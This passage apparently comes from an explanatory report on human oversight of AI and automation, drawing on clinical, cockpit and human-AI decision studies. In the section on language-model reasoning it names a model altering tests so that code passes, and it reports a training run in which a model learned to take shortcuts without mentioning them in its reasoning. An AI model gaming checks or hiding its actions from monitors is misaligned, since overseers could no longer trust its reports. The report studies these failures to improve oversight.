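People's skill relative to the AI's mattered most. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy cannot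 explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. They did not test this directly, and people and the AI may also have made fewer of the same mistakes on the birds.

The finding does not prove that collaboration with AI fails, though it is sometimes cited as proof. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. Also, in most of the experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance, and the average result in those was slightly positive but far from conclusive.

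In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger synthesis, covering only generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments measured the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This fits the case for a diverse system over a redundant one, though the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

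Clinical data support the same conclusion. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compares six clinical settings with a total of 8,723 readings, each by one clinician on one case. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. In one set of skin-lesion readings, AI support raised the clinicians' score by about 8 points, leaving them about 2 points below the AI, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper contrasts this with a programming benchmark on which the AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. People and AI can therefore do better together than either does alone, at least where the machine can do useful parts of a job that it can't finish.

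The right comparison depends on what the organisation is allowed to do. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, it is enough reason to use the AI that doctors diagnose better with it than without it. If the organisation may also let the machine decide alone, it needs to know whether having a person check the machine's answers makes them better or worse.

### Whether the person or the machine should answer first

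A9, the pilot who returned to the computer's poor route, saw that route before he had worked out his own. Having people answer first seems safer, but until recently there was little direct evidence. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They named possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions in December 2024 and January 2025.

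In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers and decided whether to revise those answers. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table that compared its reasoning with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis.

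| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI-first and AI-second groups both scored higher than the unaided physicians. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the AI-second group, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.026). After physicians in the AI-second group consulted the AI, their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

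The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that people must always answer first. However, the AI scored well above the unaided physicians, so anything that made physicians follow it more would tend to raise their average score. Unlike the flight-planning study, the trial didn't include a case chosen because the AI gets it wrong. Physicians in the AI-first group may have been more vulnerable to the AI's errors but encountered few of them.

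The AI-second group also did not get a fully independent second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when it had already received the physician's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also reports that such input can make the AI's answers better or worse. A physician might take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the physician's own answers. Designers can prevent this fairly easily by running the AI on the case alone and saving its answer before giving it the physician's.

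Other studies favour a later check. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), scorers marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings, with AI help either from the start or in a later quality check. On the counts that clinicians use, the later check improved on unaided scoring by about four times as much as help from the start did. It also greatly reduced the scorers' tendency to undercount awakenings. Many participants still preferred AI help from the start because they found it faster and felt more confident. An organisation that chooses by asking its users may therefore pick the less accurate arrangement.

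People who answer before seeing the machine's answer can still be influenced by it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and they appeared to move further under time pressure. The paper describes this as anchoring, but moving halfway can be sensible, because the average of two independent and equally accurate estimates is usually better than either. It becomes a problem when people move as far towards a bad estimate as towards a good one.

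Many studies have people answer first, then measure whether they improve after seeing the AI's answer. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), for instance, clinicians classified throat disease more accurately after they saw an AI's assessment of the patient's voice. Such a study can show that the AI is worth consulting, but it can't show when to consult it unless it also includes a group that sees the AI's assessment first.

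People who have already answered can also be too reluctant to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and disagreed with them, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and disagreed.

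These figures let us estimate *c* and *w*. The AI was right and disagreed with the person in 21% of all cases, so people wrongly overrode about 18% of its right answers (*w*). It was wrong and disagreed in 13% of all cases, so they corrected about 45% of its wrong ones (*c*). The ratio *c*/*w* is 2.5, but it must exceed about 3.3 for checking to improve on an AI that is right 77% of the time. Joint accuracy is roughly 74%, below the AI's 77%. People were good at keeping a correct answer when the AI gave bad advice, but the AI was right so often that they lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

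Berger and colleagues propose removing the person's power to override the AI. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers tested this by recombining answers that people had already given without AI. The method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, twice as often as people who had to change their own minds. But tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time. By the same rough calculation as before, the method gets about 77% right, about the same as the AI alone, although it did better than the AI in some datasets.

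The tiebreaker method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It works badly when people have little skill at the task. Some forms of AI advice with explanations did better than the tiebreaker at spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people alone got right 51% of the time. The tiebreaker's advantage over advice comes from asking people only to solve the case, which they trained to do, and not to judge the AI.

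Everett's trial and Berger's datasets are easier to reconcile if the order of answers mostly changes how willing people are to override the machine. People who see the machine's answer first accept more of its answers, right and wrong, than people who commit to their own answer first. Showing the machine's answer first should then work better when the machine is much more accurate than its users, and asking for the user's answer first should work better when the users are more accurate or the machine's errors are especially serious. Nobody has tested this by running both orders with a strong and a weak AI on the same cases.

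### The skill that checking requires

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how much expertise helps people recognise a wrong answer. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

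Experience helped, but even the experts rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The researchers made the suggestions wrong on purpose, so the study does not show how often a real product would mislead readers. A real product might make fewer errors, and readers might be even less prepared for them.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The false alarms did not change the rate for very experienced readers, which was 19 of 30 both with and without AI. The groups were very small, but these experts may have resisted the AI's errors better than Dratsch's experts because an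 AI mark points to one place, which an expert can look at and dismiss, whereas a wrong overall category gives the reader nothing specific to check.

If checking depends on skill, a useful check can become harmful as the person's skill declines, even if the machine stays the same. The person who caught half of the errors of a 90% accurate machine and overrode 4% of its right answers brought joint accuracy to 91.4%. If lack of practice reduces the share of errors they catch to 30%, joint accuracy falls to 89.4%, just below the machine's own. People probably wouldn't notice the decline, because most of the answers would still be right.

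*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments on how AI affects people who are still learning a skill. Medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans and then practised on scans of real patients. The AI gave a probability of cancer and, in the first experiment, six features of the scan that explained it. The researchers varied whether novices had this help in training, in practice, in both or in neither.

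| AI in training | AI in practice | Diagnoses correct |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% |
| Yes | No | 71% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% |

The best group approached the accuracy of experienced radiologists, which He and colleagues put at 78% to 93% for similar work. Novices who had trained with the AI also used it better, overriding 16% of its right answers, compared with 23% for those who first used it in practice. Both groups overrode about two thirds of its wrong answers (65% and 67%), so the training had not made them more gullible. In the formula's terms, training reduced *w* and left *c* almost unchanged. These rates imply that the AI alone was right roughly 80% to 85% of the time, so even the best group probably did no better than the AI.

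Novices who used the AI in practice but had not trained with it raised fewer false alarms than novices without AI, but the share of cancers they caught was 9 percentage points lower. They tended to hesitate over borderline scans that the AI had correctly called malignant. Novices who had also trained with the AI caught a share about 5 points higher than those without AI, though the evidence for this gain is weaker. A hospital that introduced the tool without training staff to use it could therefore miss more cancers even as its overall accuracy rose.

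The second experiment tested how well people did without the AI after training with it. One group had AI help for the first 15 practice cases and none for the last 15. On those last cases, they were 10 percentage points more accurate than novices who had never had AI help. Another group, which trained with only the AI's probabilities and not the explanatory features, was about 5 points more accurate. The AI's answers may have served as feedback on each case, and a human teacher's corrections might have worked as well or better.

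This is good evidence that people can still learn while using AI, but weaker evidence about Woods's worry that people lose skill when they no longer solve the problem themselves. The novices still had to read every scan and reach their own diagnosis, and the experiments covered a short period and a limited set of patients. A specialist who approves a machine's reports for years may get much less practice. Greengrass's proposal to keep part of each case for the clinician and later check their unaided performance would help to maintain *c* and show whether it was falling.

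He and colleagues also tested whether people who learn from the same AI begin to make the same mistakes, which would make a second opinion less valuable. They simulated committees in which a third novice broke the tie whenever two disagreed, and measured how far each committee fell short of what it would have achieved if its members' errors had been independent. The shortfall was 0.06 for novices without AI, 0.02 for those who used it in practice, and 0.07 for those who had it only in training. Using the AI in practice seems to have removed errors that the novices shared, while having it only in training seems to have improved individuals but left their errors at least as similar as before. A hospital that trains its staff on one AI and relies on them to catch each other's mistakes should check whether they make the same ones.

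## Showing users what the machine is doing and when it is failing

A person who checks a machine's answers can catch an error only if something they see looks wrong. In many experiments on checking, the machine gave an answer and perhaps a confidence score, and people had to find the evidence against the answer on their own. A designer can show them more of that evidence, but first has to decide what they need to see.

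A display can show what a machine is doing and the basis for its output without showing whether that output fits the situation. Suppose a program controls a hospital pump that gives a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure steady. The screen can show what the program is doing by displaying the current dose and the target pressure. It can also show why the program raised the dose by displaying the readings that led to the change. Neither would reveal that the pressure sensor has come loose and every reading is too low. To discover that, a nurse has to compare the readings with something the program doesn't use, such as a cuff on the other arm.

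Evidence of a poor fit also doesn't tell users what the program is doing. A nurse who sees a healthy-looking patient and an alarming pressure reading on the screen knows that something is wrong, but not whether the program is raising the dose in response. An accurate explanation of the last dose change is little help if the program has since switched to a different mode.

### Pilots who lost track of the automation

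Much of the early evidence comes from airliners with a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from shortly after take-off to landing. The system works in *modes*, settings that determine its targets and how it reaches them. Some modes change without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or its speed becomes unsafe. Pilots have to follow these changes mainly by reading abbreviations on their displays.

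Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, first used a questionnaire to ask 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the system had surprised them. The 135 pilots who replied gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of the mode that manages climbs and descents, and in 25 of these the pilots could not picture the path the system had calculated.

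In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew didn't enter the change. The aircraft later flew past the point where the display showed the descent should begin. Its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots by the time the pilots worked out why. It then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

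Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had a surprise to describe may have been more likely to reply. The reports so far show what kinds of problem occur, but not how often. Sarter and Woods also watched crews training on the aircraft, then used what they had learned to design an experiment.

Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Most of the pilots had no difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The flights also included unusual events that tested whether pilots knew what the automation was doing.

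Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step, though three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. The other four gave the right answer at once, but one of them did not know the reason for it. The pilots only described what they would do, so the count measures their knowledge. In a real aircraft they might have felt the throttles move, but they would have had very little time to work out why.

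Later, at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they reasonably concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to show a failure.

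Pilots were also unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots seldom discover such gaps on ordinary flights, because they can get by with a few methods they know well. Asking experienced users whether they understand a system is therefore a weak test of their understanding.

Losing track of a mode can be fatal. Before the 1990 crash at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had chosen earlier. Selecting an altitude would normally just set a new target, but this time it also put the aircraft into a descent with its engines idling. According to Sarter and Woods, the crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

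### Seeing an indication and missing what it means

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a later study that gives reason to doubt that larger or brighter mode abbreviations would be enough. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two airlines flew for an hour in a simulator while equipment tracked their eyes. The researchers planted several failures, including false mode indications and the loss of the glideslope symbol, and tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation afterwards.

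*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes a study in which researchers put the aircraft into the wrong mode during cruise, so that it would stay level when it reached the point where it was meant to descend. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was on in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

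A brighter label might have helped some of the pilots who never looked at it, but these nine had already seen it. They may not have registered which of several similar modes it named, or they may not have known what that mode would do. Either way, the display showed what the machine was doing, but the pilot had to work out that this did not fit the flight plan.

Mumaw and Billman make the broader point that where people look does not reliably show what they are paying attention to. People's minds wander while their eyes stay on the screen, and people concentrating on one task can miss something unexpected in the place they are looking. Similarly, a software record that a user opened an explanation or scrolled through the evidence shows little more than that the information was on the screen.

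### What a display should show

Christoffersen and Woods wrote that users need to see what automation is doing and will do next "relative to the state of the process". A mode abbreviation describes only the automation. A side view of the flight could relate the automation to the flight by showing the aircraft's position, the planned descent and the path the current mode will produce. If the wrong mode were keeping the aircraft level, the pilot would see a level line continue past the point where the planned descent begins.

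They also argued that many joint systems work adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that show little of what they are doing. If so, a good safety record may reflect years of workarounds rather than a good display. Those workarounds may fail in an unfamiliar situation, and new staff might not know them.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, distinguish the availability of data, which only requires that they appear somewhere, from observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to get their meaning. The critical test is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. The mode abbreviations did badly on this test. Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew through an altitude where it should have levelled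 off, and by then they might have little time to recover.

Woods and Sarter wanted displays to emphasise changes, show what should happen next, and form patterns that pilots can check at a glance. The moving map already did this for horizontal navigation. It lets pilots quickly see when the programmed route turns the wrong way, without reading a list of coordinates. They thought an equivalent display for climbs and descents would be much harder to design because it would have to represent four dimensions.

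Automation can also compensate for trouble without any outward sign. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, an autopilot may keep the aircraft steady by correcting more and more strongly. The crew sees a steady aircraft until the autopilot reaches its limit, and then has to take over, unprepared, an aircraft that is hard to control. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that the corrections were getting stronger. Woods and Sarter proposed that displays should show when automation is having difficulty or approaching its limits.

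They warned that simple alarms are often set to go off too early or too late, and that a sound for every automatic correction would be a nuisance. They preferred signals that become stronger in stages. The paper presents these as goals for designers to develop and test, and does not show that such signals work. The same underlying problem appears in current software. An AI agent that has tried the same failing command nine times may show its user the same "working" message as one that is nearly finished. Showing the number of failed attempts would be a simple improvement.

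### Doctors and a failing heart-sound program

The cockpit studies are more than 30 years old, apart from the eye-tracking work, and they concern a complicated system with many modes. People might do better with a machine that performs one simple task. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians: 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still in training and 11 experienced physicians.

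Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had edited the recommendations to control how many were wrong. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it less reliable in each successive block of ten sounds.

| Block | Recommendations that were right | Accuracy of participants with the AI |
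|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

The unaided baseline came from half the participants, who classified each sound before they saw the recommendation. It did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings or fatigue are unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy. Participants who had seen the recommendation did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

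The formula for checking helps to explain this pattern. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy there, 58%, was the share of wrong recommendations they overrode. If they overrode the same share in the first block, they must also have overridden about 16% of the right recommendations there, making them about 3.6 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio is high enough to improve on a machine that is right 60% of the time, which requires a ratio above 1.5, but too low to improve on one that is right 90% of the time, which requires a ratio above 9. Participants could therefore have produced both results by checking in the same way throughout, without becoming more alert as the AI got worse.

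The participants do not seem to have become much more alert. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Anyone who realized that it was always wrong in the last block could have classified every sound correctly by choosing the opposite of its recommendation.

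### Why answering first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected people who classified each sound before seeing the recommendation to catch more of the AI's errors, but this group did no better overall. In the last block, they were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. The effect of the order varied significantly between blocks (*p* = 0.037), but the difference in the last block alone could be due to chance (a simple comparison of the two groups gives *p* ≈ 0.09). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

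This counts against the idea that asking for the user's answer first is most useful when the machine performs poorly. Answering first gives people something to compare with the machine's answer, but it does not show them which of the two is wrong. Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial classifications as the experiment went on, although these were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

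The decline was also hard to notice for a statistical reason. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the machine's. The doctor will disagree with a machine that is right 90% of the time on about three sounds in ten. If the machine's accuracy falls to 60%, that rises to between four and five. Nobody could reliably detect such a small change from ten cases, especially as the trials included no feedback on which classifications were right. Over 200 cases, however, disagreements would rise from about 60 to 90, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

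A hospital could count those disagreements even if no individual doctor could. It would need to record each doctor's answer before showing the recommendation, and having that record may be a better reason for asking people to answer first than any immediate gain in accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to track changes across many patients, because a doctor under time pressure is less able to see those changes.

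The study has several limits. Reliability always fell in the same order and much faster than it would in most real failures. Participants heard isolated sounds, with no patient to examine and no other tests. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the mismatch and how much from the wrong recommendations. The first three blocks had no such mismatch, and participants already did worse with the AI than without it in the second and third.

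### Whether explanations solve the problem

One reply is that participants received only a single word, "normal" or "abnormal", and would have done better with reasons. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes explanations among its 14 guidelines for designers. It distinguishes *global* explanations, which describe how the system generally turns data into answers and where it tends to fail, from *local* ones, which give the reasons for a particular answer. A local explanation might show that a program classified a heart sound as abnormal because of a murmur between the first and second beats, so a doctor could listen to that part again.

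Local explanations can help even when the user agrees with the machine. If a doctor and a program both suspect a murmur, but the program based its answer on a burst of background noise, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Without the explanation, the doctor would probably take the agreement as confirmation.

Explanations seemed to help the novices who learned to read lung scans and the people who judged hotel reviews in Berger's datasets, probably by giving them knowledge they lacked. That is different from helping people notice when the machine is wrong. In an experiment on nurses by Morey, Rayo and Woods, annotations did not prevent misleading AI output from making performance worse.

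An explanation can accurately describe why a machine made a decision without revealing that the machine's data don't match the real situation. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects obstacles on a clear road because its sensors are muddy. A local explanation would correctly give the sensor readings as the reason the car is braking, but it relies on the same faulty data as the decision. A passenger can recognise the error by looking through the windscreen.

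For this reason, Jalaeian and colleagues have a separate guideline that displays must reveal when a system no longer matches the world, even if the system has no internal sign of it. At a minimum, the display should show the world's current state next to the machine's interpretation of it. They also recommend showing each reading alongside past values, expected values and related data. For instance, a hospital's slow-heartbeat alarm may go off constantly for a marathon runner. If the display also shows the runner's normal resting rate, the nurse can see that the heart is fine and the alarm threshold is wrong for this patient.

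These guidelines are well argued but not yet backed by experimental results. Jalaeian and colleagues reviewed 120 articles and revised the guidelines twice, first after eight practitioners had used them to evaluate designs and again after 13 had. This shows that designers can apply them. The paper calls for tests of how well the guidelines work in practice.

The heart-sound study partly tested putting the machine's output beside the underlying data. Participants could replay each sound as often as they liked, and they saw it as a graph of the sound wave and as a spectrogram, a picture of its pitch over time. Most still didn't notice that the AI was failing, so having the raw data nearby is not enough. But the display did not show how the AI had interpreted the data, so participants could not compare the AI's interpretation of a particular moment with their own.

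A more specific display might have worked better. A heart-sound program could mark the suspected murmur on the graph, much as the aneurysm program marked one place on a scan for readers to check. This would help mainly with false alarms, because there is nothing to mark when the program misses a murmur. To help doctors catch missed murmurs, the program could provide a normal recording from the same part of the chest, which would give them some chance of hearing the difference.

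Designers can also leave the recommendation out. Jalaeian and colleagues rank technologies by how strongly they intervene, from displaying data neutrally, through highlighting and recommending, to taking over. They advise intervening no more strongly than the situation needs, because a misleading intervention does more damage when it is forceful. For example, a heart-sound program could highlight an unusual stretch of the recording without naming a diagnosis. This would give the doctor more work, and it wouldn't help a doctor who can't interpret the highlighted stretch. Leaving out the recommendation makes most sense for skilled users, and where the machine's errors could do serious harm.

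### What a language model's written reasoning reveals

Many language models now write out their reasoning at length in ordinary language, before they answer or while they carry out a task, which the older machines could not do. A user can read that a model has searched a folder, found two versions of a contract and selected the later one. This text appears to show both what the model is doing and the basis for its output.

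Such text can expose errors. If a model writes that it will assume all prices are in dollars, and the user knows that some are in euros, the user can stop it before it finishes. In a coding task, a model might write that it can't make the program work and will change the test so that the program passes. A supervisor who reads this has good reason to reject the result.

Being reassured by text that contains nothing suspicious is much riskier. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

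A team that monitored the model only by reading its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but part of that improvement came from the model no longer mentioning shortcuts it still took. Google counted these unmentioned shortcuts, so it must have had a way to identify them that didn't depend on the model mentioning them.

This was one training run with an unusual mistake, so we can't estimate from the figures how often other models leave out something important. They do show that training can change how much the text reveals, and that the change may look like progress. An organisation that buys a model usually cannot tell whether something similar happened when the model was trained, so it should treat an admission in the reasoning as strong evidence of a problem but take only weak reassurance from the lack of one.

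The surrounding software can automatically log the files the model opened, the commands it ran and the changes it made. This log is a better source on the model's activity than the model's reasoning. If the reasoning describes a repair to the program and the log shows an edit to the test, the user should believe the log. Neither the reasoning nor the log shows whether the result fits the situation. To check this, a programmer could run tests that the model had no access to, and a lawyer could compare the summary of a contract with the contract.

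Written reasoning also takes time to read, and users can miss an important sentence in a long text, much as pilots can miss a mode on a crowded cockpit display. Woods and Sarter's preference for showing changes and patterns suggests a shorter view, which might list the assumptions the model has made, the steps that failed and any difference between the task it was given and the one it completed. Another program would probably have to prepare this list and could also leave things out, so users would still need access to the full log.

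### How to check whether users notice a failure

A designer can test whether a display works by planting a failure and observing what users do. The following procedure combines methods from the cockpit and heart-sound studies.

1. **Choose a failure that the machine will not report.** It could be a wrong mode, a missing signal, an outdated record or a series of wrong answers. Use a simulator or past cases, so that nobody comes to harm.
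2. **Define success in advance.** Write down what a user who noticed the failure would do, and by when. In the cockpit study, pilots had to select the right mode before the point of descent.
3. **Mix in normal sessions.** If users report failures just as often when nothing is wrong, they are guessing. Don't tell them which sessions contain a failure, but explain the purpose afterwards.
4. **Record actions before asking questions.** Mumaw and Billman consider appropriate action perhaps the best single measure, because it normally requires people to have noticed and understood the problem. A question during the session may itself alert them.
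5. **Ask an open question, then a direct one.** First ask whether anything seemed unusual, and only then whether the machine became less reliable. In the heart-sound study, three times as many people reported the decline when asked directly, and some of them may only have recognised it with hindsight.
6. **Find out where the others went wrong.** Check whether they looked at the relevant information, then ask what it means and what the machine would do next. People who never looked may need a more noticeable display. Those who looked but did not understand need a clearer one or better training, and those who understood but did not act may have lacked time or a usable control.
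7. **Change the display and repeat the test with new users.** People who have already met the planted failure will be looking for it.

A small test can reveal a serious problem with a display but can't establish that the display is safe. If 18 of 20 users notice a failure, the share of all users who would miss it could be anywhere from about 1% to 32% (95% confidence interval).

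## Making the machine predictable and easy to redirect

A user can see what a machine is doing and still not know what it will do next. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's customer records. Its log shows that it has found 300 pairs of records with the same name and is comparing their addresses. The office manager reading the log can't tell whether the agent will then merge each pair, delete the older record or ask her what to do. She also can't tell which pairs it will get wrong, such as a father and son who share a name and a house. She needs to see the agent's plan to foresee its next step. Foreseeing its errors requires knowing how such agents tend to fail, which she can't learn from one day's log.

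Suppose she does realise that the agent is about to delete the older records, which contain the payment history. This helps only if she can make the agent keep them. If all she can do is close the program, leaving half the records merged, she may decide it is safer to let the agent finish.

### What team members need from each other

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, derived requirements for machines from the way people coordinate. People who work together need an agreement to do so, usually unspoken, which includes warning the others before dropping out. They must be able to predict one another's actions well enough to plan their own. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may break traffic rules, but can switch on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car is no longer predictable.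 Each person must also be able to redirect the others when conditions or priorities change. They also need *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share, and have to repair it when they notice a misunderstanding.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. For example, a machine should signal that it is having trouble before it fails, interpret people's signals, and take part in negotiating goals when the situation changes. It should also help limit the effort of coordinating. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a brigade commander called a staff member to make sure he had noticed a change on their shared display. The display did not show the commander who had noticed it, so he had to take the time to find out.

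Some of the requirements conflict. A machine that adapts to its user may become harder to predict, and the user may then be reluctant to adapt to it. As a partial remedy, Klein and colleagues describe setting explicit limits that people can change while the machine is running. If the office manager forbade the agent to delete records without approval, she could rely on it not to do so, but she still wouldn't know which records it would merge.

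Klein and colleagues based their proposals on research into human teams and cockpit automation, and did not test a machine that met all ten challenges. They expected that machines might one day be team members, but only in the way a young child or a novice can be. Current language models are much better than 2004 programs at some parts of teamwork, such as understanding a loosely worded request. But they can also respond to it in many more ways, which makes their next step harder to predict.

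### One task, step by step

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned observability, predictability and directability into a design method. The designer divides a task into steps and rates whether each team member could do each step reliably, less than reliably, only in part, or not at all. The designer then rates whether anyone else could help, and whether that help would be essential or just make the step more reliable or efficient.

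Each kind of help the designer chooses to support adds requirements. Suppose a robot can't always tell whether it can drive over an obstacle, but a person can. The person has to see the obstacle, know that the robot will ask before proceeding, and have a way to give it the answer. The robot's software also has to be able to use that answer. In an earlier paper on the method, Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody can help a machine navigate unless its navigation program accepts outside guidance.

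The team used the method in 2013 for a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. An operator controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The table summarises the team's analysis of picking up the hose.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | What the operator must see or foresee | How the operator directs the robot |
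|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Operator | Nobody | Live video of the scene | Places a virtual hose over the real one |
| Walk to the hose | Robot | Operator, with the destination but not with balance | Whether the virtual hose has drifted away from the real one | Drags the virtual hose back into place |
| Position the hand | Either, but neither reliably | Each can help the other | Whether the arm can reach the chosen position | Moves a virtual arm or individual joints |
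| Check the grip | Operator | Nobody | The hand and hose from any angle | Changes, repeats or skips an action |

The team used the table to decide where to spend its time. Because of the network delay, the operator could do little to keep the robot balanced, so the team put much of its work into making the robot walk reliably. The team did not develop software to recognise the hose, since the operator could do that easily. That entry might well be different with current vision software, and the analysis has to be revised as the machine improves.

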